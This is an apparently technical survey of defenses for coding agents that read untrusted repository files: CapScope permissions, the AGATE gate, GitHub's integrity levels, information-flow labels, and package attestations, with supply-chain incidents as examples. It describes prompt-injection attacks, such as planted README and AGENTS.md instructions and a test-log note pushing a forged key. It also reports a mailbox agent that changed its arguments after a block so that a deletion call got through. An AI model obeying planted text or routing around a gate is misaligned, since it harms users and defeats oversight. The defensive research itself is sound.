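The last of these comes with a rule that "agent authorship does not create authority to execute or export content". Writing Monday's summary of the web page about time zones doesn't by itself give the agent permission to act on the summary or send it out.

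To detect copied text, the gate stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches and compares them with what the agent is about to send. This can catch a secret key even when a hostile file labels it a "checksum", but rewording can defeat it. In a simulated mailbox task, the gate blocked a call because of the data in it, but the agent then changed the arguments, and a second call reached the tool for permanently deleting messages.

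Text matching also blocks legitimate work. The gate refused at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Of the eight refusals, five involved legitimate reuse of text, two came from false matches on file names, and only one correctly applied the operator's rule. This is worrying for coding agents, which constantly copy text from one file to another, although AGATE treats work inside a declared workspace more leniently. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often the refusals made a task fail. They also didn't compare attacks with and without the gate under otherwise equal conditions, so their study can't show how many attacks the gate prevents.

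### Fixing permissions before reading

CapScope, a system by Bouras and colleagues, determines the agent's permissions before the agent reads the contents of any file, so the system does not have to judge the text.

They call creating permissions "minting". A separate model call receives only the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling, the most that any agent may do during the task. Each permission, or capability, combines a type of action (reading, writing or running a command) with a scope, such as a folder or a specific command. For the midnight bug, the ceiling might let the agent read the project, change files in the source folder and run the tests. A hostile README can't add to the ceiling, because the ceiling is set before anything opens the README.

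The main agent then delegates parts of the work to sub-agents, each with its own narrower set of permissions. A sub-agent may receive a permission only if the ceiling allows everything that permission allows. For example, the sub-agent that tests the code can read and run the tests but can't change any source files, while the one that writes the fix can.

The harness checks every call against the permissions of the agent that made it. If *e* is a type of action and φ is a test of whether the arguments are in scope, a call to tool *t* with arguments *a* runs only if that agent holds a permission (*e*, φ) for which

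type(*t*) = *e* and φ(*a*) is true

The harness also splits compound commands and checks each part, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover another command attached to them.

In Bouras and colleagues' example of the forged signing key, the planted note appears in the test log. The sub-agent that reads the log can't change source files, so CapScope blocks the change. A single list of permissions for the whole task couldn't block it, because the list would have to allow source changes for the repair.

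If an agent needs to take a step that its permissions don't cover, the harness can ask the developer to approve that one step. In the booking session, installing the time-zone package would probably trigger an approval prompt, since neither the developer's request nor the file names suggested it. That prompt would be far more useful than repeated warnings about untrusted context, because it would identify the one step the developer hadn't expected.

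Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on small Python repairs, with approval requests turned off. They used five bugs, planted text in five kinds of places and ran each combination three times under each of four sets of permissions, for 300 runs in all. They counted an attack only if the unwanted action left a trace on the disk.

| Permissions | Unwanted action carried out (of 75 runs) | Repair completed (of 75 runs) | Mean time (seconds) |
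|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 |
| Permissions chosen for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 |

The list of forbidden actions hardly helped, because the planted instructions were for ordinary project work that the list didn't mention. Giving each agent its own permissions, instead of a shared set, cut the number of successful attacks from 33 to 3 without reducing the number of repairs. The model was still easy to fool and attempted the unwanted action in 34 of the 75 runs with CapScope.

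On average, CapScope took more than twice as long as the unrestricted agent, partly because agents often retried actions it had blocked. Seven repairs failed. In two of them, the ceiling left out a permission needed for the fix. In another two, the sub-agent running the tests found the right fix, but the main agent didn't pass it to a sub-agent that could apply it. The other three passed their tests but ran out of time.

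All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the main agent normally reads before it delegates work. CapScope can fail here if a sub-agent receives broader permissions than it needs, or if planted text influences how the main agent describes a subtask and therefore which permissions the sub-agent gets. The ceiling still applies in both cases.

CapScope also doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a permission it needs. The sub-agent that repairs the date code must be able to edit that code, so a hostile comment could lead the sub-agent to write a subtly wrong fix. Permitted commands can do harm too, because running the tests runs the project's code and search commands can read files outside the permitted folders. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend using a sandbox in addition to CapScope. They tested it with one model on small repairs, and for a large migration, the permissions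 would be harder to predict from file names alone.

### Which designs need to know whether a file is trustworthy?

These designs differ most when the harness misclassifies a file. The table shows the information each design requires and what happens if the harness mistakenly treats a hostile README as trusted.

| Design | What the harness must know about a file | Effect of trusting a hostile README |
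|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Its trust label | The planning model can read the README and act on it |
| CaMeL | Nothing for the plan; its source for the data policies | The plan stays the same, but text from the README can fill arguments that require trusted data |
| Influence-based labels | Its trust label | The README stays in the second run, and the answer counts as trusted |
| AGATE | Its origin, for the data check | The README can't grant permission, but the gate may let its text go where it shouldn't |
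| CapScope | Nothing | None, because CapScope gives no file a trust label |

FIDES and influence-based labeling depend most on correct labels. Siddiqui and colleagues assume someone has supplied them, and Costa and colleagues took theirs from the known attacks in their benchmark. If the harness labels every local file as trusted, there is nothing for FIDES to hide or for influence-based labeling to remove.

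AGATE has a milder version of this problem. If an operator declares the whole project folder a trusted source, the library's README gets the same origin as the team's own files. The README still can't authorize anything, because AGATE doesn't accept permission from text.

CapScope can treat the whole repository as untrusted because its agent keeps the same permissions after reading a file. This makes it the most practical of these designs for a project whose files nobody has labeled. But it only limits the agent's actions, and doesn't help the agent decide what to believe. CaMeL also leaves open what to believe when a quarantined model writes a patch.

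Bouras and colleagues suggest combining CapScope with data-flow tracking. In the booking service, CapScope could limit every session, and the harness could use labels only for the few permitted actions that send data out. The labels would help only if they distinguished the colleague's reviewed code from a stranger's README, which requires evidence about each file. For example, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a code change from an authenticated maintainer might justify a less restrictive label.

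## Trusting repository content by who wrote and reviewed it

GitHub already labels content by this kind of evidence in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running coding agents automatically. A developer writes a file that describes a recurring task, such as sorting new bug reports, and sets when the agent runs and what it may do. GitHub's automation service then starts the agent on a schedule or when something happens in the repository, so nobody is there to check what the agent is about to read. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 25,014 of these workflows in 5,051 repositories.

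The system's integrity filter hides GitHub content from the agent unless the people who run the project wrote it or have vouched for it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, calls scanning text for attacks a "cat-and-mouse game" because attackers learn to rephrase. The filter checks who posted an item and what happened to it afterwards, and ignores its wording.

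The filter's default settings matter because few developers write their own defenses. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) classified the instructions in 288 workflow files and found that only 9.4% of the files addressed prompt injection. They did not count safeguards in the files' configuration, so the other files may still be protected.

### The five levels

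GitHub gives each issue, pull request, comment and commit an integrity level.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and all commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from a branch inside a public repository; everything in a private repository; recognized bots |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
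| None | Everything else, such as a comment from somebody with no previous connection to the project |
| Blocked | Content from users on the project's block list |

The starting level of trust depends on author association and merge status, both of which GitHub already records. Author association is the posting account's relationship to the repository, such as owner or first-time contributor. Merge status is whether a change has reached the default branch, the main line of the project's history. Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository, because they can't write to the original. So if a pull request comes from a branch inside the repository, someone with write access put that branch there.

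Who wrote a piece of content and who reviewed it can suggest different levels of trust. A volunteer's pull request to the booking service starts at unapproved and moves to merged when a maintainer accepts it. It then ranks above the maintainer's own comments, which stay at approved.

### What the gateway removes

The workflow's author sets a minimum level, which defaults to "approved" in public repositories. The agent's requests for GitHub content pass through the MCP gateway, a separate program that fetches the content, works out each item's level and removes anything below the minimum. The gateway returns the rest to the agent and logs what it removed and why.

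A model can't follow an instruction it never receives, so this protection works equally well whether or not the model is easily misled. But it also hides useful text. In one run that Khelifi and colleagues collected from the OpenFeature project, an agent was supposed to sort a new issue, but the gateway withheld the issue and the agent could only report that it couldn't read it.

GitHub recommends a minimum level of merged or approved for agents that change code, and lower levels for agents that sort reports from the public. GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance sets its sorting agent to unapproved and describes the agent as seeing all incoming content. That contradicts GitHub's definitions, which rank a user who has never contributed to the project at none, below unapproved. A customer reporting a fault in the booking service would probably rank at none, so the agent wouldn't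 see the report.

A lower minimum is less dangerous than it would be on a developer's machine, because these agents can't write to GitHub directly. They submit proposed changes, and a separate job carries out only the kinds the workflow's author has allowed, such as adding a label.

### Endorsement by label or reaction

Maintainers can approve a single item without trusting its author in general. They choose one or more approval labels, and any issue or pull request with one rises to approved. They can also turn on reactions, so that a thumbs-up or heart from a trusted member has the same effect. Raising an item's level this way is endorsement in the information-flow sense. A refusal label lowers an item to none, as does a thumbs-down from a trusted member by default. Projects can also list outside users whose content always counts as at least approved.

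These decisions can conflict, so GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* fixes the order in which the gateway applies them. It starts from the level that association and merge status give, and uses the first rule that matches:

1. If the author is on the block list, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level is none.
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level is the higher of the starting level and approved.
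4. If the item has an approval label, the level is likewise the higher of the two.
5. Otherwise the starting level stands.

Suppose a stranger reports the midnight bug. The report's level starts at none, and a maintainer's approval label raises it to approved. If a colleague then adds a refusal label because the report contains a customer's password, the level drops back to none, even though the approval label is still there. Rules 3 and 4 take the higher level so that an endorsement never demotes a merged change.

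An endorsement is weak evidence that content can be trusted if the endorser didn't read it closely. People give a thumbs-up to show that they want a feature, without considering whether an agent should read the request. Automation can also add labels. In one workflow that Khelifi and Oukhay's study reproduces, an agent marks an issue as accepted whenever somebody assigns the Copilot agent to it. If a project also used that label for approval, the label would show only that somebody wanted the issue fixed, not that they had read it closely. The documented rules also check only whether a label is present, so they miss any edits the author makes after a maintainer has approved the text.

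### Decentralized information-flow control

The levels are a simplified form of decentralized information-flow control (DIFC), which lets data owners define their own labels. Earlier systems usually relied on a central administrator to define them. In DIFC, every agent and piece of data has a secrecy label and an integrity label, each of which is a set of tags. Secrecy tags record which restricted sources the data came from, and integrity tags record the grounds for trusting it.

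Let S(*a*) and I(*a*) be the secrecy and integrity tags of an agent *a*, and S(*r*) and I(*r*) those of a resource *r*, such as an issue. The agent may read the resource only if

S(*r*) ⊆ S(*a*) and I(*r*) ⊇ I(*a*)

and may write to it only if

S(*a*) ⊆ S(*r*) and I(*a*) ⊇ I(*r*)

where ⊆ means that the first set lies entirely within the second, and ⊇ the reverse. The integrity half of the reading rule is the filter. If an agent's minimum includes the tag for approved content in the booking repository, it can't read a comment that lacks that tag. The secrecy half of the writing rule would stop an agent that had read a private repository from posting in a public one. According to GitHub Next, Agentic Workflows tracks secrecy without yet using it to prevent leaks between repositories, although GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway's own documentation, already describes a secrecy check for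 servers that write data out.

GitHub divides the work between two components. A guard interprets GitHub's data and assigns tags, for example by giving a collaborator's comment the approved tag. A reference monitor then compares the sets of tags, using rules that don't depend on what any tag means. To cover another service, such as a bug tracker, engineers need to write a new guard but don't have to change the monitor.

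FIDES lets an agent read untrusted text but lowers the context's label, while GitHub's gateway keeps the agent's level fixed and blocks the read. Biba proposed both approaches in the 1977 MITRE report and called the second strict integrity. Strict integrity avoids label creep, but only if everything the agent reads passes through the gateway.

### Do local files pass through the filter?

Files in the project folder almost certainly don't pass through the filters on GitHub content. According to GitHub's documentation on checkouts, the system copies the repository into the agent's workspace before the agent starts. The agent can then read the files with ordinary shell commands, which GitHub's *Tools* lists separately from the tools for fetching GitHub content. GitHub's *Security Architecture* also treats file system access and network traffic control as separate concerns, and puts the gateway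 between the agent and its MCP servers. A second filter covers requests from GitHub's command-line program, but opening a file on disk makes no request to GitHub.

The gap makes little difference to the project's own files when an agent works on the default branch, because the filter would have rated them merged anyway. It matters more for packages that a setup step downloaded and for test output, since neither has a level. It also matters when a pull request triggers the workflow, because the system then checks out the unmerged change.

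After checking out a pull request, GitHub's system restores the agent's configuration from the branch that the change would be merged into, so the pull request can't rewrite the settings of the agent that examines it. This bases trust on where files came from, but only for a few local files. The system also fetches one exact commit, identified by its hash, to prevent the code from changing between the trigger and the run. GitHub warns that a matching hash "proves commit identity, not that PR code is safe to execute with credentials".

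### The booking session with GitHub's levels

A harness on a developer's machine could assign the same levels to files. The table compares these levels with the labels a location rule gives.

| Item | By location | By GitHub's levels | Who vouched for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Trusted | Merged | Whoever merged each change |
| The colleague's date code | Trusted | Merged | The colleague, and a reviewer if the team requires one |
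| The date library's README | Trusted | No level in this project | The library's maintainers |
| The test log | Trusted | No level | Nobody |
| The time-zone package | Trusted | No level in this project | The package's maintainers |

Suppose the harness treats merged and approved content as trusted and anything without a level as untrusted, and applies FIDES's basic rules. The context stays trusted after the agent reads AGENTS.md, so the agent can run the tests. It couldn't do that when all repository content counted as untrusted. Reading the log then makes the context untrusted. The agent can still read and edit the date code, but the harness blocks the time-zone package. A location rule would have allowed the package on a stranger's recommendation.

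Unfortunately, it also blocks the second test run and the final push. With better labels, the agent can see the failure and write a fix, but it can't check the fix. A harness that settled permission for test runs in advance, as CapScope does, could allow that check and still stop the package. Removing low-level items, as GitHub's gateway does, would be worse here because the agent would lose the log it needs.

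Whether the README has a level also depends on how the agent reads it. If the agent fetched it from the library's own repository, where it is on the default branch, the gateway would rate it merged. The library's maintainers did vet it, but for their own purposes. By default, the filter accepts any repository the agent can reach, so a team that wants "merged" to mean "merged by us" has to restrict the agent to its own repositories.

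### After a merge

A stranger's contribution gets the top trust level as soon as a maintainer merges it. GitHub treats the merge as an endorsement, which is fair if the maintainer read the change with an agent in mind. Few do, and in a small test by Kao and colleagues, none of the 15 reviewers identified the step planted in a README. The top level also doesn't mean that a second person looked at the change, because it covers every commit on the default branch, including those a developer pushed without review. Some teams use automatic checks to catch such commits. Earthly, a maker of build tools, lists one that requires every commit in a release to have arrived through a merged pull request.

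GitHub has two schemes that label the files of public repositories differently. Its MCP server's scheme, documented on pkg.go.dev, marks them all as untrusted because outsiders can get text into them through pull requests. The gateway gives those same files its highest level. The MCP server's label is based on who might have written the text, while the gateway's is based on who accepted it. Acceptance seems the better test for an agent about to follow AGENTS.md, since a team has to be able to adopt a volunteer's good suggestion as its own rule.

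Acceptance is a much weaker test for code copied from elsewhere. Suppose the colleague copies the date library's entire source, including its README, into the booking repository, as teams often do to protect themselves from upstream changes. All of it is now merged content with the colleague's name on the commit, so it moves from no trust to the highest trust level. Yet the text is the same as in the downloaded package, and quite possibly nobody has read any more of it than before.

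*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) cites a proof by the researcher Louck that if an attacker can pass text through a trusted intermediary, such as an agent's own summary, no defense that judges only the text or its chain of derivation is sound. The record has to fix the text's origin when the text first enters the system. For the booking team, that would mean noting in the commit that adds the library where it came from, and having the harness use that note instead of the colleague's name.

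### Private repositories

In a private repository, every item counts as approved, and the gateway applies no filter by default. Setting a minimum level of "approved" would change little, since it would remove only what the team had blocked or refused. The MCP server's scheme also trusts files in private repositories, on the grounds that only collaborators can write there. Here both schemes go back to trusting content by its location, using the repository's visibility instead of the folder's path.

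However, collaborators can add text that other people wrote. If the booking company's support software files each customer complaint as an issue in a private repository, every complaint reaches the agent as approved content. Setting the minimum level to "merged" would keep the complaints out, but also nearly all of the team's own discussion. It would be better to have the software post through an untrusted account, but that wouldn't work here because the scheme rates everything in a private repository by the repository, not the account.

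### Poster, author and approver

The filter identifies the account that posted an item, but someone else may have written the text, and a third person may have approved it. For example, a maintainer might paste a customer's email into an issue, and a colleague might then add an approval label. Association describes only the poster, who sometimes didn't choose the words, as the census of hidden text found with notes that GitHub copies from a project's template.

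Bots routinely post text that someone else wrote. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, opens a pull request when a new version of a package appears, and usually includes the package's release notes. The gateway recognizes Dependabot as a trusted bot and rates the pull request as approved. The package's maintainers, who have no role in the project, wrote the release notes.

If an account is stolen, someone other than its owner can post under the owner's name. GitHub Next acknowledges that comments from an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account will still count as approved, and relies on the firewall, the sandbox and the limits on writing to contain the damage. The danger is realistic, since the Miasma worm spread through stolen tokens. A project can block the account once somebody notices, but that doesn't remove commits already in the files on disk.

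The check on who posted the content can fail too. GitHub (2025) had earlier introduced lockdown mode, a simpler filter for content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a flaw in lockdown mode. The server stored what one user could see and do in a repository and reused that result for other users, so it could pass an outsider's text to the model as safe.

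A harness also can't rely on the author names in a project's local Git history, because Git lets anyone who makes a commit enter any name and email address. A stranger's commit can therefore carry a maintainer's name. GitHub's filter avoids this problem because it uses the logged-in account for comments and ignores the author of merged commits. A local harness can check whether a commit is signed. The committer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that this key made the signature and that the commit hasn't changed since.

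A signed commit proves only that somebody used the signing key, so Earthly goes slightly too far in describing signed commits as proof that the claimed author made them. The signer may have stolen the key, and even the key's owner may have copied the code or asked an agent to write it. Package signatures have the same limit.

### Provenance and intent

The main objection to this kind of trust is that a known author can mean harm and an unknown one can be right, and even a perfect record of who posted, wrote and approved the text would not change that. Karunanidhi, who tested provenance as a defense for agents' memory, says that provenance is "only correlated with maliciousness, never identical to it". In the census of READMEs, the project's own lead developer had added one of the two attacks. A filter based on the author's association with the project would have let that text through and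 removed a stranger's accurate bug report.

Karunanidhi's experiments show both the benefits and the drawbacks of using provenance. When plainly worded false statements made up 1.2% of a memory's contents, the accuracy of its answers fell from 85% to 30%. A screening system that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test refused none of the 360 false statements, because nothing in their wording showed they were false. The memory also ranked entries by how well they matched the question and how trusted their source channel was. This ranking made no measurable difference when trust had little weight, but giving trust more weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a collection where most untrusted entries were harmless.

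But when the correct facts had arrived through untrusted channels, the same setting excluded all of them, and accuracy fell to 4%. The questions were about remembered conversations, not code, but the booking agent is in a similar position because the best explanation of how the library treats midnight is in a README that nobody on the team wrote. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much untrusted material the memory returns instead of ranking it lower, but has not built such a system.

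Provenance is useful even if it doesn't reveal intent, because a program can check it without judging what a text means. An attacker therefore gains nothing by rewording the text and has to obtain a maintainer's approval or account. Provenance also identifies a maintainer who can answer for the text and who, unlike somebody with a throwaway account, has a position to lose. If a hostile line turns up in AGENTS.md, the team can find out who merged it, undo the change and, if necessary, withdraw that person's access.

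People are mostly held responsible for what they wrote or approved only after the harm is done, and if an account was stolen, the account's owner is blamed first. That responsibility is a good reason to let a merged AGENTS.md set the rules for testing, because the team can reverse a bad rule, but a poor reason to let it choose where copies of customers' bookings go, because the team can't reverse a disclosure.

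## What signatures, attestations and pinned versions prove

GitHub's levels don't label the date library's README or the time-zone package, because nobody in the booking project wrote or merged them. The same is true of most files in a typical project folder, which come in packages from npm or from PyPI, the main registry for Python. The project's own history shows little about them beyond a name and a version number. Registries and package managers keep better records of origin, but engineers designed these records to protect code that runs, not text that a model reads.

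### Lockfile hashes

A lockfile is a file in the repository that lists the exact version of every package the project uses, including the dependencies of dependencies, usually with a hash of each. When a developer installs the project, the package manager downloads each package as a compressed archive, calculates its hash, and stops the installation if the result differs from the recorded hash. A match proves that the developer has the same bytes as whoever created the entry.

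The package manager records the hash of whatever the registry supplied when somebody added the package, so those bytes may have been malicious from the start, as with an approved hook. The hash doesn't help when the booking agent installs the time-zone package, because that package is new to the project and has no earlier entry to compare with.

Lockfiles still protect against the npm worms, which spread by publishing new versions of existing packages. A team that installs strictly from its lockfile keeps getting the old version until somebody updates the entry. The risk is therefore greatest during updates, which developers increasingly leave to agents.

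The package manager checks the archive at installation, not the unpacked files that an agent reads weeks later. Any program that runs in the project folder can change a README in the meantime, much as the library in NVIDIA's test wrote its own AGENTS.md. The lockfile would still look correct. A harness could catch this by comparing the file on disk with the copy in the archive.

### Signatures

The value of a package signature, like that of a commit signature, depends on whose key made it. npm signs packages with the registry's own key, which proves that the archive came from npm and that nobody altered it on the way. An attacker who publishes through a maintainer's stolen account gets a signature from the same key.

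A maintainer's own signature is more informative but harder to use. Maintainers have to keep a key safe for years, and users have to find out which key belongs to whom. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in 2023, after an audit found that users had no meaningful way to verify many of them.

### Build attestations

A build attestation is a signed statement that records which system built a package and from which source. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard, defines what the statement contains and how well the build system must protect it. Sigstore, a free public service, lets a build system sign without keeping a long-lived key. When maintainers publish to npm through GitHub's automation service, the process goes roughly like this:

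1. The release workflow starts on GitHub's computers, and GitHub issues it an identity token, a short-lived credential that names the repository and the workflow.
2. The build job creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the public key to Sigstore with the token.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
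4. The job builds the package and signs a statement that contains the package's hash, the repository, the commit and the workflow.
5. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log, which anyone can search and from which nobody can quietly remove an entry.
6. npm publishes the package together with its attestation.

A user's software can then accept the package if the signature is valid and

H(archive) = *h* and *R* = *R*ₑ

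where *h* is the hash in the attestation, *R* is the repository it names and *R*ₑ is the repository the user expects. The second equation is easy to forget. An attacker can get a perfectly valid attestation for a malicious package built from the attacker's own repository, so a program that accepts any valid attestation will let it through. With the right repository specified, the check is effective against dependency confusion, in which an attacker registers an impostor package. SLSA (2026) gives this as the main benefit of the attestations npm produces today.

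In the booking session, however, the agent has never used the time-zone package before, so it has to find out which repository the package should come from. If it takes the address from the README that recommended the package, the same strangers have supplied both the package and the address used to check it.

PyPI has accepted attestations since 2024. The usual kind proves which workflow uploaded a file, but doesn't quite prove which source the file came from.

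SLSA grades build systems by level. At Build Level 2, a hosted system produces and signs the attestation. npm's built-in attestations reach this level. Level 3 also isolates builds, so that one build can't influence another and code inside a build can't reach the signing credentials.

| Question | Lockfile hash | Signature | Build attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the archive the team recorded earlier? | Yes | No | No |
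| Did the holder of a certain key sign these bytes? | No | Yes | Yes, with a key tied to a workflow |
| Which source and build system did the package come from? | No | No | Yes |
| Did anyone review the source? | No | No | No |
| Did the build do only what the maintainers intended? | No | No | No, though Level 3 rules out some kinds of tampering |
| Is it harmless? | No | No | No |

### XZ Utils

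XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in nearly every Linux system. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the overworked maintainer to share the job. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions with a hidden back door, which would have let anyone with a certain key run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March while investigating why remote logins had become about half a second slower. By then the two versions had reached the test editions of several Linux distributions, but few ordinary servers.

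A lockfile hash would have matched, because the archive was exactly what Jia Tan had uploaded. The signature was valid too, because Jia Tan had signed the archive with their own key.

A build attestation would have come closer to exposing the attack. Part of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive. If the project had built its releases on a hosted system from the repository alone, Jia Tan would have had to put the script in the repository too, where others could see it. As a maintainer, Jia Tan could have done that, and it might have gone unnoticed, since nobody had objected to the disguised test data in the about five weeks it had been there.

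The xz backdoor also weakens the argument that a known maintainer can be trusted because they have a position to lose. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the role of maintainer in order to abuse it, and nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name.

### Worms with valid attestations

The original Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 spread largely by using stolen npm tokens to publish poisoned versions of packages. A release that an attacker uploads with only a stolen token has no attestation from the project's own build system. If a package's earlier releases all had attestations, a missing one would have been a useful warning.

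In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript libraries, with valid attestations that named the correct repository, workflow and branch. According to VentureBeat, the worm they used, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes on May 11 and had spread to 172 packages on npm and PyPI within 48 hours.

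The attestations were accurate because the attacker had got inside the real release process. An outsider's pull request ran code in the project's automation without being merged. That code poisoned a cache, which the release workflow later loaded. The attacker's code then took the identity token and published the packages from inside the workflow. The security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, explained that an attestation confirms which pipeline made a package but not whether the pipeline behaved as intended.

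The packages' signatures were genuine, but SLSA says the build system behind them didn't meet Level 3, its strongest grade, which forbids this kind of cache poisoning. VentureBeat and others had reported that the packages had Level 3 attestations. SLSA has a standard to defend, but the requirement is clear and the correction seems right. A check on the expected repository and workflow would still have passed. A better clue was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, because the project's own test step caught a problem after the stolen token had been used. SLSA estimates that an alert on such runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

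Level 3 would not have stopped the ChainDrop worm in August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads. They pushed malicious files straight to the main branch and immediately made a release, which the build system signed as usual. An isolated builder would have produced the same malicious package from those files. Muncaster counted more than 430 affected packages on August 5, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a figure three times as high on the same day.

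GitHub's integrity filter would also have given keyv's malicious files its highest level, because that level covers every commit on the default branch. SLSA's newer Source Track fits this attack better because it records how each commit was made, including whether the project's review rules were in force and the change met them. A user who refused packages without evidence of review would have refused this one. The same rule would have given less protection against the XZ Utils attack, because the attacker was entitled to review changes.

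Two later attacks followed the pattern. On August 28, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of one npm package, all with valid attestations. In September, the security firm CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised package with valid provenance, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. The campaign abused trusted publishing, in which npm accepts uploads from a named workflow without a stored password. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in trusted publishing itself that exposed packages with 10 million downloads.

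Attestations made these attacks easier to investigate by identifying the workflow and commit behind each bad release. But by autumn 2026, a valid attestation was poor evidence that a new release was safe, because attackers had learned to publish through the systems that produce attestations.

SLSA suggests having an independent party rebuild the package from its source, so that the check doesn't depend on the original build system. That party can publish its own copy or, if the build always gives identical output, compare it with the original. A clean rebuild would have differed from the TanStack packages, and from the XZ Utils release if the rebuilder had started from the repository. In ChainDrop's case it would have matched, because the malicious files were in the source.

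### A pinned version that four agents didn't check

A hash protects users only if their software checks that what they received matches it. Coding agents can install plugins, which bundle tools, scripts and instructions for the model, from online marketplaces. After reviewing a plugin, a marketplace can pin it to one commit, identified by its hash, so that the author can't swap in a different version. The security company AIR reported that 925 skills, a similar kind of add-on, were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

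AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, describes a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI handled these pins. The agents requested the pinned commit but never verified that the files they received belonged to it. Somebody who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would report that it had installed the pinned version. The victim didn't have to click on anything, and even a flawless marketplace review wouldn't have prevented the attack. AIR notes that a marketplace can't fully fix the problem because the agent resolves the pin.

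The fix is to check what arrived against the pin and stop if they don't match, which Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes as one line of code. AIR told the four companies in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code that month, and OpenAI has since fixed Codex. As of September 21, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google planned none for Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found that the release notes for the fixed version of Claude Code didn't mention the change, so a team that uses release notes to decide when to update could easily have missed it.

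Attackers had to control a plugin's repository to exploit the flaw. A stolen maintainer account gives them that control, and ChainDrop and Miasma show that such accounts are not hard to get.

### What an agent could do with these records

Suppose the booking team's harness finds that the date library's README matches the copy in the archive, that the archive matches the lockfile, and that a valid attestation ties the archive to the library's usual repository. These checks make it fairly certain that the README came from the library's maintainers or from somebody who had broken into their accounts or release process, which the file's path alone could not show.

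These facts are most useful for deciding whether to run the library. The attestation is evidence that the library's maintainers released this code, and it gives the agent some reason to believe their README.

A valid attestation doesn't give a README authority over the agent or make an address in it a safe place to send data. A harness that turned a valid attestation into a single "trusted" label would make the same mistake as one that trusts files because of where they are stored.

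The attestation also doesn't distinguish text from code. It covers the whole archive, so a volunteer's lightly reviewed correction to the README gets the same attestation as the core of the library. It covers only what existed when the build system signed it. The warnings that the library writes to the test log, with customers' words inserted, are new text, so no attestation covers them, even though the code that printed them was attested.

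Plugins are a partial exception, because their instructions are meant for a model. If the booking team reads a plugin's instructions, approves them and pins that commit, a harness that verifies the pin can reasonably let the agent follow them. The instructions get their authority from the team's approval, and the hash shows that the text hasn't changed since the team read it.

A harness could also use the records to notice changes, and pause when a package loses the attestation its earlier releases had or when the attestation names a different repository or workflow. This would catch a simple upload with a stolen token, but not TanStack or ChainDrop. Against those, waiting a few days before installing new versions would probably help more, because researchers tend to find worms quickly. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has offered such a delay since 2025. The delay also holds back security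 fixes, unless somebody makes an exception.

Few teams could check every attestation for hundreds of packages themselves. Under SLSA, a verifier can instead examine several kinds of evidence and publish one signed verdict for users to check. This would suit a harness well, as long as the team trusts the verifier.

### Authenticated origin and narrower labels

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that code changes from an authenticated maintainer or signed API documentation might justify a narrower taint label or a more permissive but carefully scoped policy.

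In the booking service, the README's label could be "written by the date library's contributors" instead of "untrusted". A policy could then let the README influence how the agent calls the library's functions, but not which new packages it installs or where it sends data. The agent could use the README's explanation to fix the midnight bug, but would still need the developer's approval to install the time-zone package.

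The paper cautions that authentication "must not automatically confer trust", so a policy has to authorize each relaxation, and the harness still has to enforce that policy while the agent runs. These conditions matter because the poisoned TanStack releases from the worm attacks would have qualified for the narrower label, and the damage would then have depended on what the policy permitted under that label.

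Narrower labels also don't prevent label creep, because an agent that has read documentation from a dozen packages carries the labels of all their contributors. The team would need a policy for that whole combination of labels and would have to maintain it as the dependencies change.

The paper names no deployed system that relaxes labels on this basis, though parts of one exist. npm and PyPI publish attestations for packages, and GitHub's gateway assigns levels based on authenticated accounts but gives none to packages on disk. FIDES can enforce labels once somebody supplies them. To connect these parts, a harness would have to verify a package's attestation when installing it, store the result where the agent can't change it, and look it up whenever the agent opens one of the package's files.
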